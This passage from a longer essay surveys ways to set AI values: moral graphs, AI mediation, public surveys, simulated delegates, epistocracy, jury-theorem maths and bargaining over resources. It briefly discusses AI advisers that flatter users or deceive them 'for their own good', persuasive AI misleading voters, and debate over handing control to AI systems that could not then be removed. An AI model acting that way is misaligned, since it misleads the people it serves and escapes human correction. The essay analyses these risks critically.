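In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to collect people's reasons for their views. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about three divisive questions, including how an AI should advise someone considering an abortion, and helped them state the value behind their answer. Participants then judged, for pairs of values, whether a person who moved from one to the other had become wiser. These judgements formed a "moral graph", in which the values that many people saw as wiser ranked highest. About 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value had not come first.

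*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains why it might help to know the reasons behind people's rankings. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings alone make a moral argument look like a difference in taste, and nobody can see where to begin a compromise. The paper acknowledges that methods for representing values in this richer way are still mostly theoretical. The moral graph also depends on participants sharing some idea of wisdom, and they may not.

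OpenAI paid for the moral graph through a 2023 grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that experiments in the programme ran into frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who took part, and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

### AI as a mediator

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that a small group could accept. When they secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to dissent, which suggests the statements reflected what people had written.

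Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the method into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and published their results in 2024. Each member of a group writes an opinion. The system drafts many group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group those with the best predicted rankings. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In trials with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The lead is modest, but the system can mediate thousands of groups at once.

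In 2024, Taiwan used a similar process to consult citizens about fraudulent online adverts. They met in 45 online rooms for about an hour, and language models combined their ideas into a set of proposals. Experts answered questions about whether the proposals would work, and then everyone voted. According to a talk in the SayIt archive, more than 85% supported the proposals, and the organisers showed the result to all three parties in parliament. Parliament passed a law against online fraud that summer.

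A mediator has some power because a group could often accept any of several statements, and the mediator selects which ones the group sees. If one company's model mediated discussions across the world, a slight bias in its wording could skew them all in the same direction. Organisers can reduce this risk by having models from rival developers write competing drafts and by letting participants submit their own.

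### Surveys across countries

Most of these trials took place in one country, but OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts on sensitive subjects. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

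The 80% figure may overstate support for the rules. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have drawn on that data as well as on the Model Spec. The sample was also far from representative of humanity, since all participants could read English and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not show participants the final proposals. It also said that changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed.

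The Collective Intelligence Project runs a more regular survey, Global Dialogues, which polls about 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round. Unlike a single survey, repeated rounds can show whether an opinion lasts. The organisers publish the data, but developers do not have to use it.

### Simulated citizens and AI delegates

Real deliberation is too expensive for most of the decisions an AI makes. Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, estimated that one reasonably representative assembly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a chatbot faces millions of value questions. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023), he suggested training a model on a small number of real deliberations and having it imitate them on new questions:

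1. Collect value questions, such as whether a chatbot should tell a certain joke.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss the questions with help from AI, and record what they say. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it, then combine their conclusions by compromise or a vote.

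Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT that let users object to an answer and start a simulated deliberation about it, which they could read or join. If the simulated citizens also objected, a human would review the answer. Organisers could rerun a debate with different simulated citizens to see whether the outcome depended on who took part. Leike meant the simulation as a cheap approximation of human deliberation and wanted real people to keep making the important decisions.

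The simulation might include small groups that a lottery would miss. Leike gives the example of an Asian transgender man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes the novels of Greg Egan. But if no such person exists, nobody can check whether the model has represented him correctly. Leike expects simulations to be least reliable for unusual views, so the simulation may misrepresent the small groups it includes.

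Other designs give each living person a delegate. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes projects in which language models represent individuals by predicting their judgements on policy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each participant tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an AI delegate to speak for them, and telling a single AI what they thought. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for telling a single AI.

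On that scale, the delegates closed just over half the gap between using the single AI and taking part in person. On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, they closed 68% of it. Neither result measures how delegates compare with a discussion among humans, since the other four speakers were always AI agents. When the researchers asked about that comparison, participants split evenly, and one complained that their delegate had been "steamrolled".

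Anthis and colleagues also ran almost 6,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named exact figures or spoke later. Agents based on Claude had more influence than those based on four rival models. Giving each person one delegate therefore does not guarantee equal influence. People would have a reason to make their delegates wordy and uncooperative, and those who could afford a better model might gain an advantage. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but nobody has tested this yet.

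### What the trials support

| Trial | What the organisers fixed beforehand | What changed in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Veil of ignorance, 2023 | The principles on offer | Nothing announced |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The topic, 21 starting statements and what counted as relevant | A test model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Moral graph, 2024 | Three questions | Nothing announced in ChatGPT |
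| Habermas Machine, 2024 | The questions, on British public policy | Nothing, since the trial was not about AI's values |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | The prompts and possible answers | Some changes to the Model Spec, after internal review |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | Most questions in each round | Developers may use the data or ignore it |
| AI delegates, 2026 | Four priorities for each budget | Nothing, since the budgets were an exercise |

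The trials are good evidence that ordinary people can agree on how a chatbot should behave by default. On the median statement in Anthropic's trial, the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. A developer that wants acceptable defaults should therefore ask the public rather than guess.

Agreement on wording can hide disagreement about what to do. Anthis and colleagues first had their agents write policies in ordinary language. In 1,000 discussions the agents agreed as early as possible, so the researchers switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority meant less for another. Humans agree less readily than simulated people, but they can also accept the same wording while disagreeing about what to do. For example, almost anyone could accept that society should treat conscious machines with appropriate care, but this leaves open which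 machines are conscious, whether they may vote and whether anyone may create a billion of them.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording such disputes in the constitution of a national AI model, which would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would give the majority's and minority's versions equal standing, and the same people would draft both so that neither side got worse wording. A model could then present both views or leave the decision to a human. This suits a chatbot that answers questions about abortion, but it does not help with decisions about creating artificial minds, which need one rule for everybody.

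The trials also don't show that a collective process can restrain anyone powerful. Ireland's government held a referendum because the country's constitution required one to make the change. No law requires an AI company, or a government with a large army, to follow the results of a survey.

### Whether simulated citizens can consent

Like coherent extrapolated volition, a simulated deliberation predicts people's consent without obtaining it. Simulated citizens cannot refuse to take part, campaign against the result or suffer under it. Leike accepts much of this, listing the lack of real participants as a large weakness in the plan's legitimacy and admitting that there would be nobody to blame for a bad decision.

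Defenders can compare a simulation to elected representatives, who also decide most things without asking voters, but voters chose those representatives and can remove them. A simulation could have some of the same authority if a real assembly approved its use, could see its record and could switch it off. It would also have to be accurate. Even a simulation that matched real assemblies on 95% of a million questions would get 50,000 wrong, so people need a way to reopen a case, such as Leike's button.

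This makes simulation reasonable for small, reversible decisions, such as whether a joke is acceptable, but a poor way to authorise a lock-in. Leike himself notes that making simulated citizens better informed would probably change their values, as education changes people's. The designer would then have to decide which changes count as learning, and the real citizens might not recognise the result as their own.

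### Who sets the agenda

A sponsor that chooses the question can get a useful answer without risking anything important. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They could not use the process to say that Anthropic should build its models more slowly, or not at all. Even within that topic, the researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so, although whether it should have such means is also a value question.

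Sponsors have a practical reason for giving participants example statements. When Huang and colleagues ran a pilot without any, participants were often confused and made suggestions that the researchers could not use. In the final trial, only 21 of the 275 statements people voted on were examples, so they probably did not affect the result much. This is a fair defence of giving examples, but it does not justify letting the company decide what is out of scope.

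Participants can help choose the questions. In June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans about the risks of AI. According to SayIt, the participants helped set the agenda for the online forum that followed. An independent organiser could go further and let one randomly chosen group pick the questions for the next group.

The organiser would then need oversight too. Beltoft and colleagues simulated their process and found that it stayed stable even if half the citizens making suggestions acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee judging them acted in good faith. Anyone trying to capture such a process would therefore target the committee, so its members should be chosen by a lottery that no sponsor controls.

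### Signs of a process that is only consultation

In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to justify what they have already decided. On the middle rungs, they inform and consult people but keep the right to ignore them. Citizens share or hold power only on the top rungs. Beltoft and colleagues accept consultation but want every organiser to admit which rung a process is on.

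A sponsor's promise at the start is weak evidence that it will act on what participants decide. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but after they reported in 2020, the government weakened or dropped many of the proposals. A better test is whether the sponsor accepts proposals that would leave it with less money or control. If it adopts only the changes it finds convenient, it is consulting participants rather than letting them decide, however many people take part.

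It is also a bad sign if participants never see the final text, if the sponsor sets no deadline for replying, or if the same minority loses round after round. Observers can detect these repeated losses only if the organisers publish the losing proposals. OpenAI released its survey data and discussed some of the proposals it turned down, which is better than most. But it made the decisions itself and did not return to the participants, so its survey was still consultation.

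A developer could give up more control by signing a contract before an assembly meets. For example, it might agree that any proposal with two-thirds support takes effect within 90 days unless an independent safety body finds it dangerous, and let the assembly's members enforce the contract in court. For decisions that bind every developer, states would have to give the assembly its powers by law. Anyone who wanted to rule could try to take over a permanent world assembly with such powers, so it would be safer to draw new members for each question and dissolve the assembly after the vote.

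## Equal votes or more weight for the competent

Citizens' assemblies and referendums count everyone equally, so a person who has studied machine consciousness for twenty years has no more say than someone who has just heard of it. Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable or competent. This is appealing when a decision about AI might last for centuries.

### The case for unequal votes

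John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted almost every adult to vote, apart from people living on poor relief and a few other groups. Most voters would then be manual labourers, who he feared would know too little about politics and favour laws that benefited their own class. He therefore proposed plural voting, which gives educated people extra votes. He warned that without some such counterweight, universal suffrage might do more harm than good.

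Mill would have judged education partly by occupation, so that a banker might have more votes than a labourer. But he did not want educated people to be able to outvote everyone else combined, and he wanted anyone, however poor, to be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. Britain already gave graduates of some universities a second vote, and Parliament ended the practice only in 1948.

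The American philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the rights of people who have to live with the result. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he imagines a jury that convicts a defendant after ignoring the evidence. The defendant deserves a better jury, even if he is guilty. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is presumably unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith. Elections can have all these effects, yet a single vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to inform themselves.

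The principle applies easily to AI. Suppose a majority misread the statistics and ordered every AI to stop giving medical advice. A patient who died for lack of that advice would have much the same complaint as the defendant.

### Why being right may not make someone the boss

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denies that this entitles them to rule. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat without having any right to impose that diet.

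Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept, where "qualified" excludes seriously unreasonable views. He thinks epistocracy fails this test because qualified people disagree about who is wise. A Catholic and a utilitarian might agree that moral experts exist but name different people.

Brennan answers that he never claimed knowledge gives anyone a right to rule, only that incompetence takes the right away. A defendant can reject a bad jury without claiming a right to choose the verdict. But when a test removes some voters, the others decide for everybody, and someone must justify this to the people who failed. Estlund thinks equal votes are easier to justify because they don't rank people's judgement. His argument also has a weak point, since someone must say which views are qualified, and people whose views are ruled out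 may feel as excluded as people who fail Brennan's test.

Competence tests also tend to favour people who already have advantages. Suppose a town has 400 well-off voters and 600 poor ones, and 60% of the well-off pass a test of political knowledge but only 30% of the poor do. If only those who pass may vote, 240 well-off people and 180 poor people remain, and the well-off share of the vote rises from 40% to 57%. If everyone keeps one vote and those who pass get a second, the well-off have 640 of 1,420 votes, or 45%.

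Brennan expects such gaps, but replies that votes do little for poor people who do not know which policies would help them. Officials could also adjust the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size. Estlund doubts that this would be enough, because educated people may share biases that nobody has noticed and so nobody can correct. Officials can also abuse the tests. In the American South, they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress suspended the tests in 1965. A test of knowledge about AI would favour the people who build it, who have a financial interest in the outcome.

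Other philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, object to the inequality itself. They argue that if some people's judgement officially counts for more, the rest become their inferiors, even if the resulting laws are good. Weighting votes by stake also makes them unequal, but it does not rank anyone's judgement. Mill thought only a fool would take offence at wiser people having more votes. Brennan argues that a society could treat the right to vote like a driving licence, which nobody regards as a mark of dignity. But a driving licence, unlike a vote, gives its holder no say over the laws that others must follow.

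### Whether there are moral experts

Weighting votes on value questions by competence requires experts on values as well as on facts. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers are good candidates, because they know the arguments, have practice at spotting bad reasoning and have time to think.

In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training makes moral judgement steadier. They gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public, and varied the order. Some puzzles were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. A bystander might save them by diverting the trolley towards one person, or by pushing one person in front of it. People who read about the pushing first tend to judge the diversion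 more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that making participants pause and consider other ways of describing a case did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these puzzles were no less susceptible to it, and they were just as sensitive as other academics to whether a question described the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost.

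Extra votes would give more weight to philosophers' verdicts, but the experiments found no advantage in those verdicts. The experiments used a few artificial puzzles, and they do not show that philosophers judge worse than other people. A philosopher whose verdict depends on the order of two examples may still know which arguments have failed, so the evidence fits better with asking philosophers for arguments than with giving them extra votes.

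Even if moral experts exist, outsiders would struggle to identify them. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but people who disagree about whether a hen's pain matters have no similar record to consult, so they may choose the experts who agree with them.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, try to avoid this problem by fixing only standards that people can check. They want AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful whatever the public prefers, and would test it against forecasts, outcomes and other outside evidence. Where people dispute the goal itself, such as whether schools should aim for higher earnings or greater civic cohesion, Kazeev and Phan treat the disagreement as legitimate. Choosing the fixed standards is still a value judgement, but more people would probably accept it than a list of approved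 moral experts.

### How a crowd can outperform experts

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, applies when a group votes on two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

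C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k greater than n/2. Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³ ≈ 0.166, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.408. Their majority is therefore right about 57.5% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%.

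A larger group can therefore make up for its members' lack of expertise. A majority of 11 experts who are each right 70% of the time will be right about 92% of the time, and so will a majority of 201 people who are each right 55% of the time. The theorem can also count against democracy. If 1,001 voters are each right only 45% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Voters could easily be this unreliable about slavery in a society where most people grow up accepting it.

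Supporters of epistocracy can use the same mathematics. If voters err independently and someone knows how accurate each of them is, the most reliable rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). That weight is 0.85 for a voter who is right 70% of the time and 0.20 for one who is right 55% of the time, so the more accurate voter's vote should count about four times as much. But nobody has measured how often anyone is right about value questions.

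Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's original assumptions, although later versions relax them. They also see a tension in using it to defend public votes on AI's values, because the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, while the case for democratic approaches starts from doubt about whether there is one.

### When everyone asks the same AI

AI advice could greatly weaken the argument for unequal votes. If every voter can consult a system that is as accurate about the evidence as a specialist, voters' knowledge will differ less. But if they all consult the same system, they will also share its mistakes.

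Suppose each voter alone is right 55% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and everyone votes as it advises. Each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only when the AI is right, so its accuracy is 80% whether there are 101 voters or a billion. Groups of fewer than about 70 people would still do better by following the AI than by voting on their own independent judgments. A group of 1,001, however, would go from being wrong less than once in a thousand votes to being wrong once in five.

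Most of the damage occurs even when only a minority of voters follow the AI. In the table, 1,001 people vote. Some follow the AI, and the rest judge independently and are right 55% of the time.

| Voters who follow the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | About 99% |
| 100 | About 87% |
| 200 | About 80% |
| All 1,001 | 80% |

The independent voters split so evenly that 200 people voting together nearly always decide the result. Under the logarithmic rule, an AI that is right 80% of the time should get about seven times the weight of a voter who is right 55% of the time. If those 200 people follow the AI, it has far more weight than that, even though it has no formal vote.

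These figures exaggerate what real voters would lose, because real voters already share newspapers, parties and schools, so their judgments were never independent. The loss also depends on people copying the AI's verdict. Suppose 101 voters use AI to find evidence but judge for themselves, and each is right 65% of the time with independent errors. Their majority would be right about 99.9% of the time.

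Using several AIs helps if they make different mistakes. The majority of three independent AIs, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. But real models are not independent. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

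An adviser can also repeat voters' mistakes back to them, since models trained for human approval learn to agree with their users, as Kazeev and Phan note. An adviser trained only for good outcomes could instead learn to deceive people for their own good, because patients are more likely to stick to a treatment when its benefits are exaggerated. A persuasive AI that did this during a referendum could mislead millions of voters in the same direction.

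### When an AI's values coerce people

Even a reliable group of experts would need some right to choose values for others. Steingrüber and Baum call an approach epistocratic if designers take an AI's rules from moral theories or recognised experts, and democratic if the people affected choose them. Schuster and Kilov criticised training on public ratings or a written constitution as undemocratic. Steingrüber and Baum think this confuses the training method with who chooses the rules, because either method can put the public's rules or the experts' rules into a model.

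Nobody can prove that an AI's rules are correct, so they need some other justification, which giving the public a say might provide. Steingrüber and Baum ask how imposing rules without justification might wrong people. The people who choose the rules may be claiming authority, the power to give others reasons to act, as a teacher does by setting homework. They may also be coercing others by restricting what they are free to do. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry. For example, a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed makes its passenger go slower rather than ordering them to slow down, and the people who chose its rules are responsible.

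As with the all-subjected principle, much depends on what happens to people who go elsewhere. A shopping assistant's refusal to buy meat is coercive only if its owner has no other practical way to buy meat.

Supporters who defend democratic approaches on these grounds have to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that giving the public a say would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem without public input. Steingrüber and Baum see problems with each of these claims. For example, the public may agree on so little that developers have to add their own rules, which brings back the coercion. Experts could also prevent coercion by making sure people can always choose among several AIs with different values.

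Experts might justify a rule without claiming to know that it is right. MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which scores each option under each moral theory and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be true. Suppose the designers of the shopping assistant think there is a 60% chance that buying meat is fine, with a score of +1, and a 40% chance that it is a grave wrong, with a score of −10. Buying meat then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, while buying none scores 0. The assistant would refuse to buy meat even though its designers think meat is probably fine. With only a 5% chance of a grave wrong, buying meat would score 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45 and the assistant would buy it. The moral disagreement becomes a disagreement about the probabilities and scores, which somebody still has to choose for everyone else.

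Being able to choose between rival AIs protects shoppers, but it doesn't protect people who must all live under one rule, such as a rule on creating artificial minds. The argument from coercion is therefore strongest for the largest value questions.

### Letting AI decide because it decides better

The most extreme form of epistocracy gives the decision to an AI. This idea was publicly disputed in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational or even unethical to refuse it control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer to human drivers once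 statistics show that the cars are safer.

Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured leaving "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if an AI would decide better.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea"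 but had mixed views about letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

Two of his rivals had already taken similar public positions against letting AI govern. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose all control over the future to get it.

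Some writers openly defend handing these decisions to AI. Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander in *Handing over humanity*. Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine this, and where most of humanity would consent. Estlund's question applies here too, since an AI could be correct about everything and still have no right to rule.

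The comparison with self-driving cars works only where people agree on the goal and can measure success. Nearly everyone wants fewer deaths on the road, and anyone can count them. No similar count could show that an AI had correctly decided whether artificial minds should vote. Passengers can also go back to driving if the cars prove dangerous, but people might be unable to take power back from an AI that ran the army.

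Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks is useful, but many tasks are also governance. An AI that decides a million benefit claims is doing a task for the government and also governing the claimants. Institutions could hand over most decisions this way without anyone voting for it. Altman similarly said that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sees a "silent consensus" in the industry that this will happen. He told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)).

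Critics doubt that the companies have a plan other than a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing and his colleagues' more explicit statements suggest support for a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is more willing to believe Amodei and finds his denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but thinks AI companies reject a handover without having anything better to offer. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI at all.

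A worldwide vote could authorise a handover more plausibly than a company could. But if the AI then controlled the police and the army, voters could not reverse their decision, and people born later would never get a say. A handover that ended automatically unless people renewed it would be safer, provided enough people still knew how to govern without AI.

### Giving experts a voice without extra votes

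Experts can influence a decision without having more votes than anyone else. The simplest way is for them to brief the voters, as experts did for Ireland's citizens' assembly. Whoever chooses the experts can steer the result, so each side of a dispute should be able to choose its own experts.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the public could say which reasons matter, while experts could add important ones that people had missed or veto those they considered mistaken. Adding reasons is fairly safe because voters can ignore them. A veto gives experts much more power, and they could use it to protect arrangements that benefit them. Letting the public override a veto with a second vote could limit this risk, but the public could then repeat the mistake the experts had tried to prevent.

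Another approach leaves goals to the public and methods to experts. Robin Hanson proposed a version called futarchy, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets predict which policies would raise it. This rewards people for knowing facts without giving them extra votes. But if the measure counted only human income and lifespan, the markets would favour creating billions of suffering artificial minds whenever their work made humans richer. Rich traders might also accept losses on their bets to get a policy that was worth more to them than the money they lost.

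Brennan suggests estimating what the public would want if it knew more. Analysts would survey people's opinions, backgrounds and political knowledge, then calculate how the same population would vote if everyone had answered the knowledge questions correctly. This corrects for ignorance without excluding poor people. However, whoever writes the questions decides what counts as knowledge, and the result, like that of coherent extrapolated volition, is a prediction that nobody has consented to.

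To check how AI advisers affect votes, organisers could hold two secret ballots, one before people consult an AI and one after. If users of one model all moved in the same direction while users of other models did not, the organisers would have reason to examine that model's advice. They would also need to see the reasons it gave, because it might have given its users a true and important fact that the other models missed. The comparison fails if people consult the same AI before the first ballot, which is hard to prevent when they carry it on their phones.

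## Dividing resources by equal shares or by bargaining power

A vote, even a weighted one, gives everybody the same answer. People whose values still differ after long reflection could instead divide money, computing power or territory, and each use their share as they see fit. They would have to agree on the size of the shares, but not on the moral questions. They could take equal shares or bargain, in which case the stronger party can usually get more.

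### Why the baseline decides most of the outcome

The baseline, or disagreement point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and neither has a reason to accept less. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) explains why it isn't enough for a deal to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could help one party without hurting another. An AI that served one country and ignored its partner would be Pareto optimal, but the partner would do better to build its own AI.

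In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among deals. Let u₁ and u₂ be the value of a deal to each of two parties, and d₁ and d₂ the value of their baselines. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that gives both parties at least their baseline and maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) prove that only this rule meets four conditions. The deal must be Pareto optimal. The rule must treat the parties alike if only their names differ. The deal must not change when a party's gains are measured in different units, or when options that the parties would have turned down anyway are removed.

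Some economists drop the condition about names and give the parties unequal weights, which they usually interpret as bargaining power. The rule then maximises (u₁ − d₁)ᵃ × (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. The first party gets more of the gains as a increases.

Suppose a strong country and a weak one are dividing 100 units of computing power, and each values every unit equally. A war would destroy 40 units and leave the strong country with 90% of the remaining 60, so the war baseline is 54 units for the strong country and 6 for the weak one. The gains from peace, which the two countries have to divide, are the 40 units a war would destroy.

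| Baseline | Division of the gains | Strong country | Weak country |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (54 and 6) | Equal | 54 + 20 = 74 | 6 + 20 = 26 |
| War (54 and 6) | Weighted 90/10 by power | 54 + 36 = 90 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Equal (30 and 30) | Equal | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

The war baseline settles who gets 60 of the 100 units before anyone negotiates. The weak country also gets a larger share if the war would be more destructive. If war would destroy only 5 units, splitting the gains equally would give the strong country 88 units and the weak country 12. If it would destroy 90, the split would be 54 to 46.

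Critch notes that each party has a reason to exaggerate its baseline. If the strong country convinced its rival that it would keep 60 units after a war instead of 54, an equal split of the apparent gains would give the strong country 77.

Nash's rule can also work against people in need. Suppose a rich person and a poor person divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. Each dollar is worth the same to the rich person, but the first few dollars matter most to the poor person, for whom the value of a share rises with its square root. The rule gives the rich person $6.67 and the poor person $3.33. The poor person settles for less because losing the first few dollars would hurt them so much.

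### Whether power deserves a reward

The case for equal shares is strongest for resources that nobody made, such as the stars. AI is partly a windfall too, because developers train their models on the writing of millions of people, most of whom they never paid. The case is weaker for a data centre that a company built with its own money.

Equal shares also reduce the motive to race. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning. One could skip some safety tests, which would raise its chance to 70% but add a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the winner takes everything, skipping the tests raises that developer's expected prize from 50 to 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63. If they share the prize equally whoever wins, skipping the tests lowers it to 0.9 × 50 = 45. Skipping the tests also lowers the expected prize under an unequal split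 if the winner gets 63 or less, but raises it if the winner gets 74.

The main argument for dividing resources by bargaining power is that the strong have to agree to the division. In the war example, equal shares would give the strong country 50 units, fewer than the 54 it expects from fighting. It would prefer equal shares only if a war destroyed more than about 44 units. Critch similarly argues that if countries do not find a shared AI system attractive, they will build competing ones, and it will not matter whose values the shared system ought to have served.

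A deal that matches the parties' power may also be more stable, since neither expects to gain by breaking it. But power changes over time, and the party that grows stronger will want to renegotiate.

Rawls objected that such deals reward people for being dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, a theory that puts no limits on the starting position may produce what he called "to each according to his threat advantage". On this view, the strong country's 74 units reflect only how much damage it could do.

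In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) defended bargaining but wanted to keep threats out of it. As a baseline, economists had proposed either what people would get without cooperating or what they would get if they carried out their threats. Gauthier rejected both and used a baseline that excludes whatever a party gains by making others worse off. The strong country therefore couldn't count the 54 units it would get by fighting. But if it had built 70 of the 100 units itself without harming anyone, it could count those.

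Gauthier's reason is partly practical, because people who make a deal under coercion have little reason to keep it once the pressure ends. His rule for dividing the gains from cooperation compares how much each party concedes. The most each could hope for is all the gains, and the rule makes the largest fraction of this that any party gives up as small as possible. Applied to the war baseline, it would give 74/26, the same as Nash's rule, so he disagrees with Rawls's target about the baseline. In 2013 he stopped describing morality as a bargain, but the new rule he proposed would also divide these gains equally.

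Bargaining offers little to people who have nothing to bargain with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contracts for mutual advantage may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, because a party must contribute something or be able to cause disruption to be included. If AI replaces human labour and obeys its owners, most people could be in the same position.

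### Why a likely winner might accept equal shares

A party that expects to win might be wrong, and extra resources may matter less to it once it has plenty. Economists often represent this diminishing value with logarithmic utility, which makes every doubling of resources equally valuable. Gaining 40 units then adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to the utility of a party that starts with 10, but only ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59 if it starts with 50.

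Suppose the two countries do not yet know which of them will become the strong one. Each can agree to take 50 units or wait and find out. If waiting leads to a peaceful 90/10 division, a country with logarithmic utility should refuse equality only if its chance p of becoming the strong one satisfies

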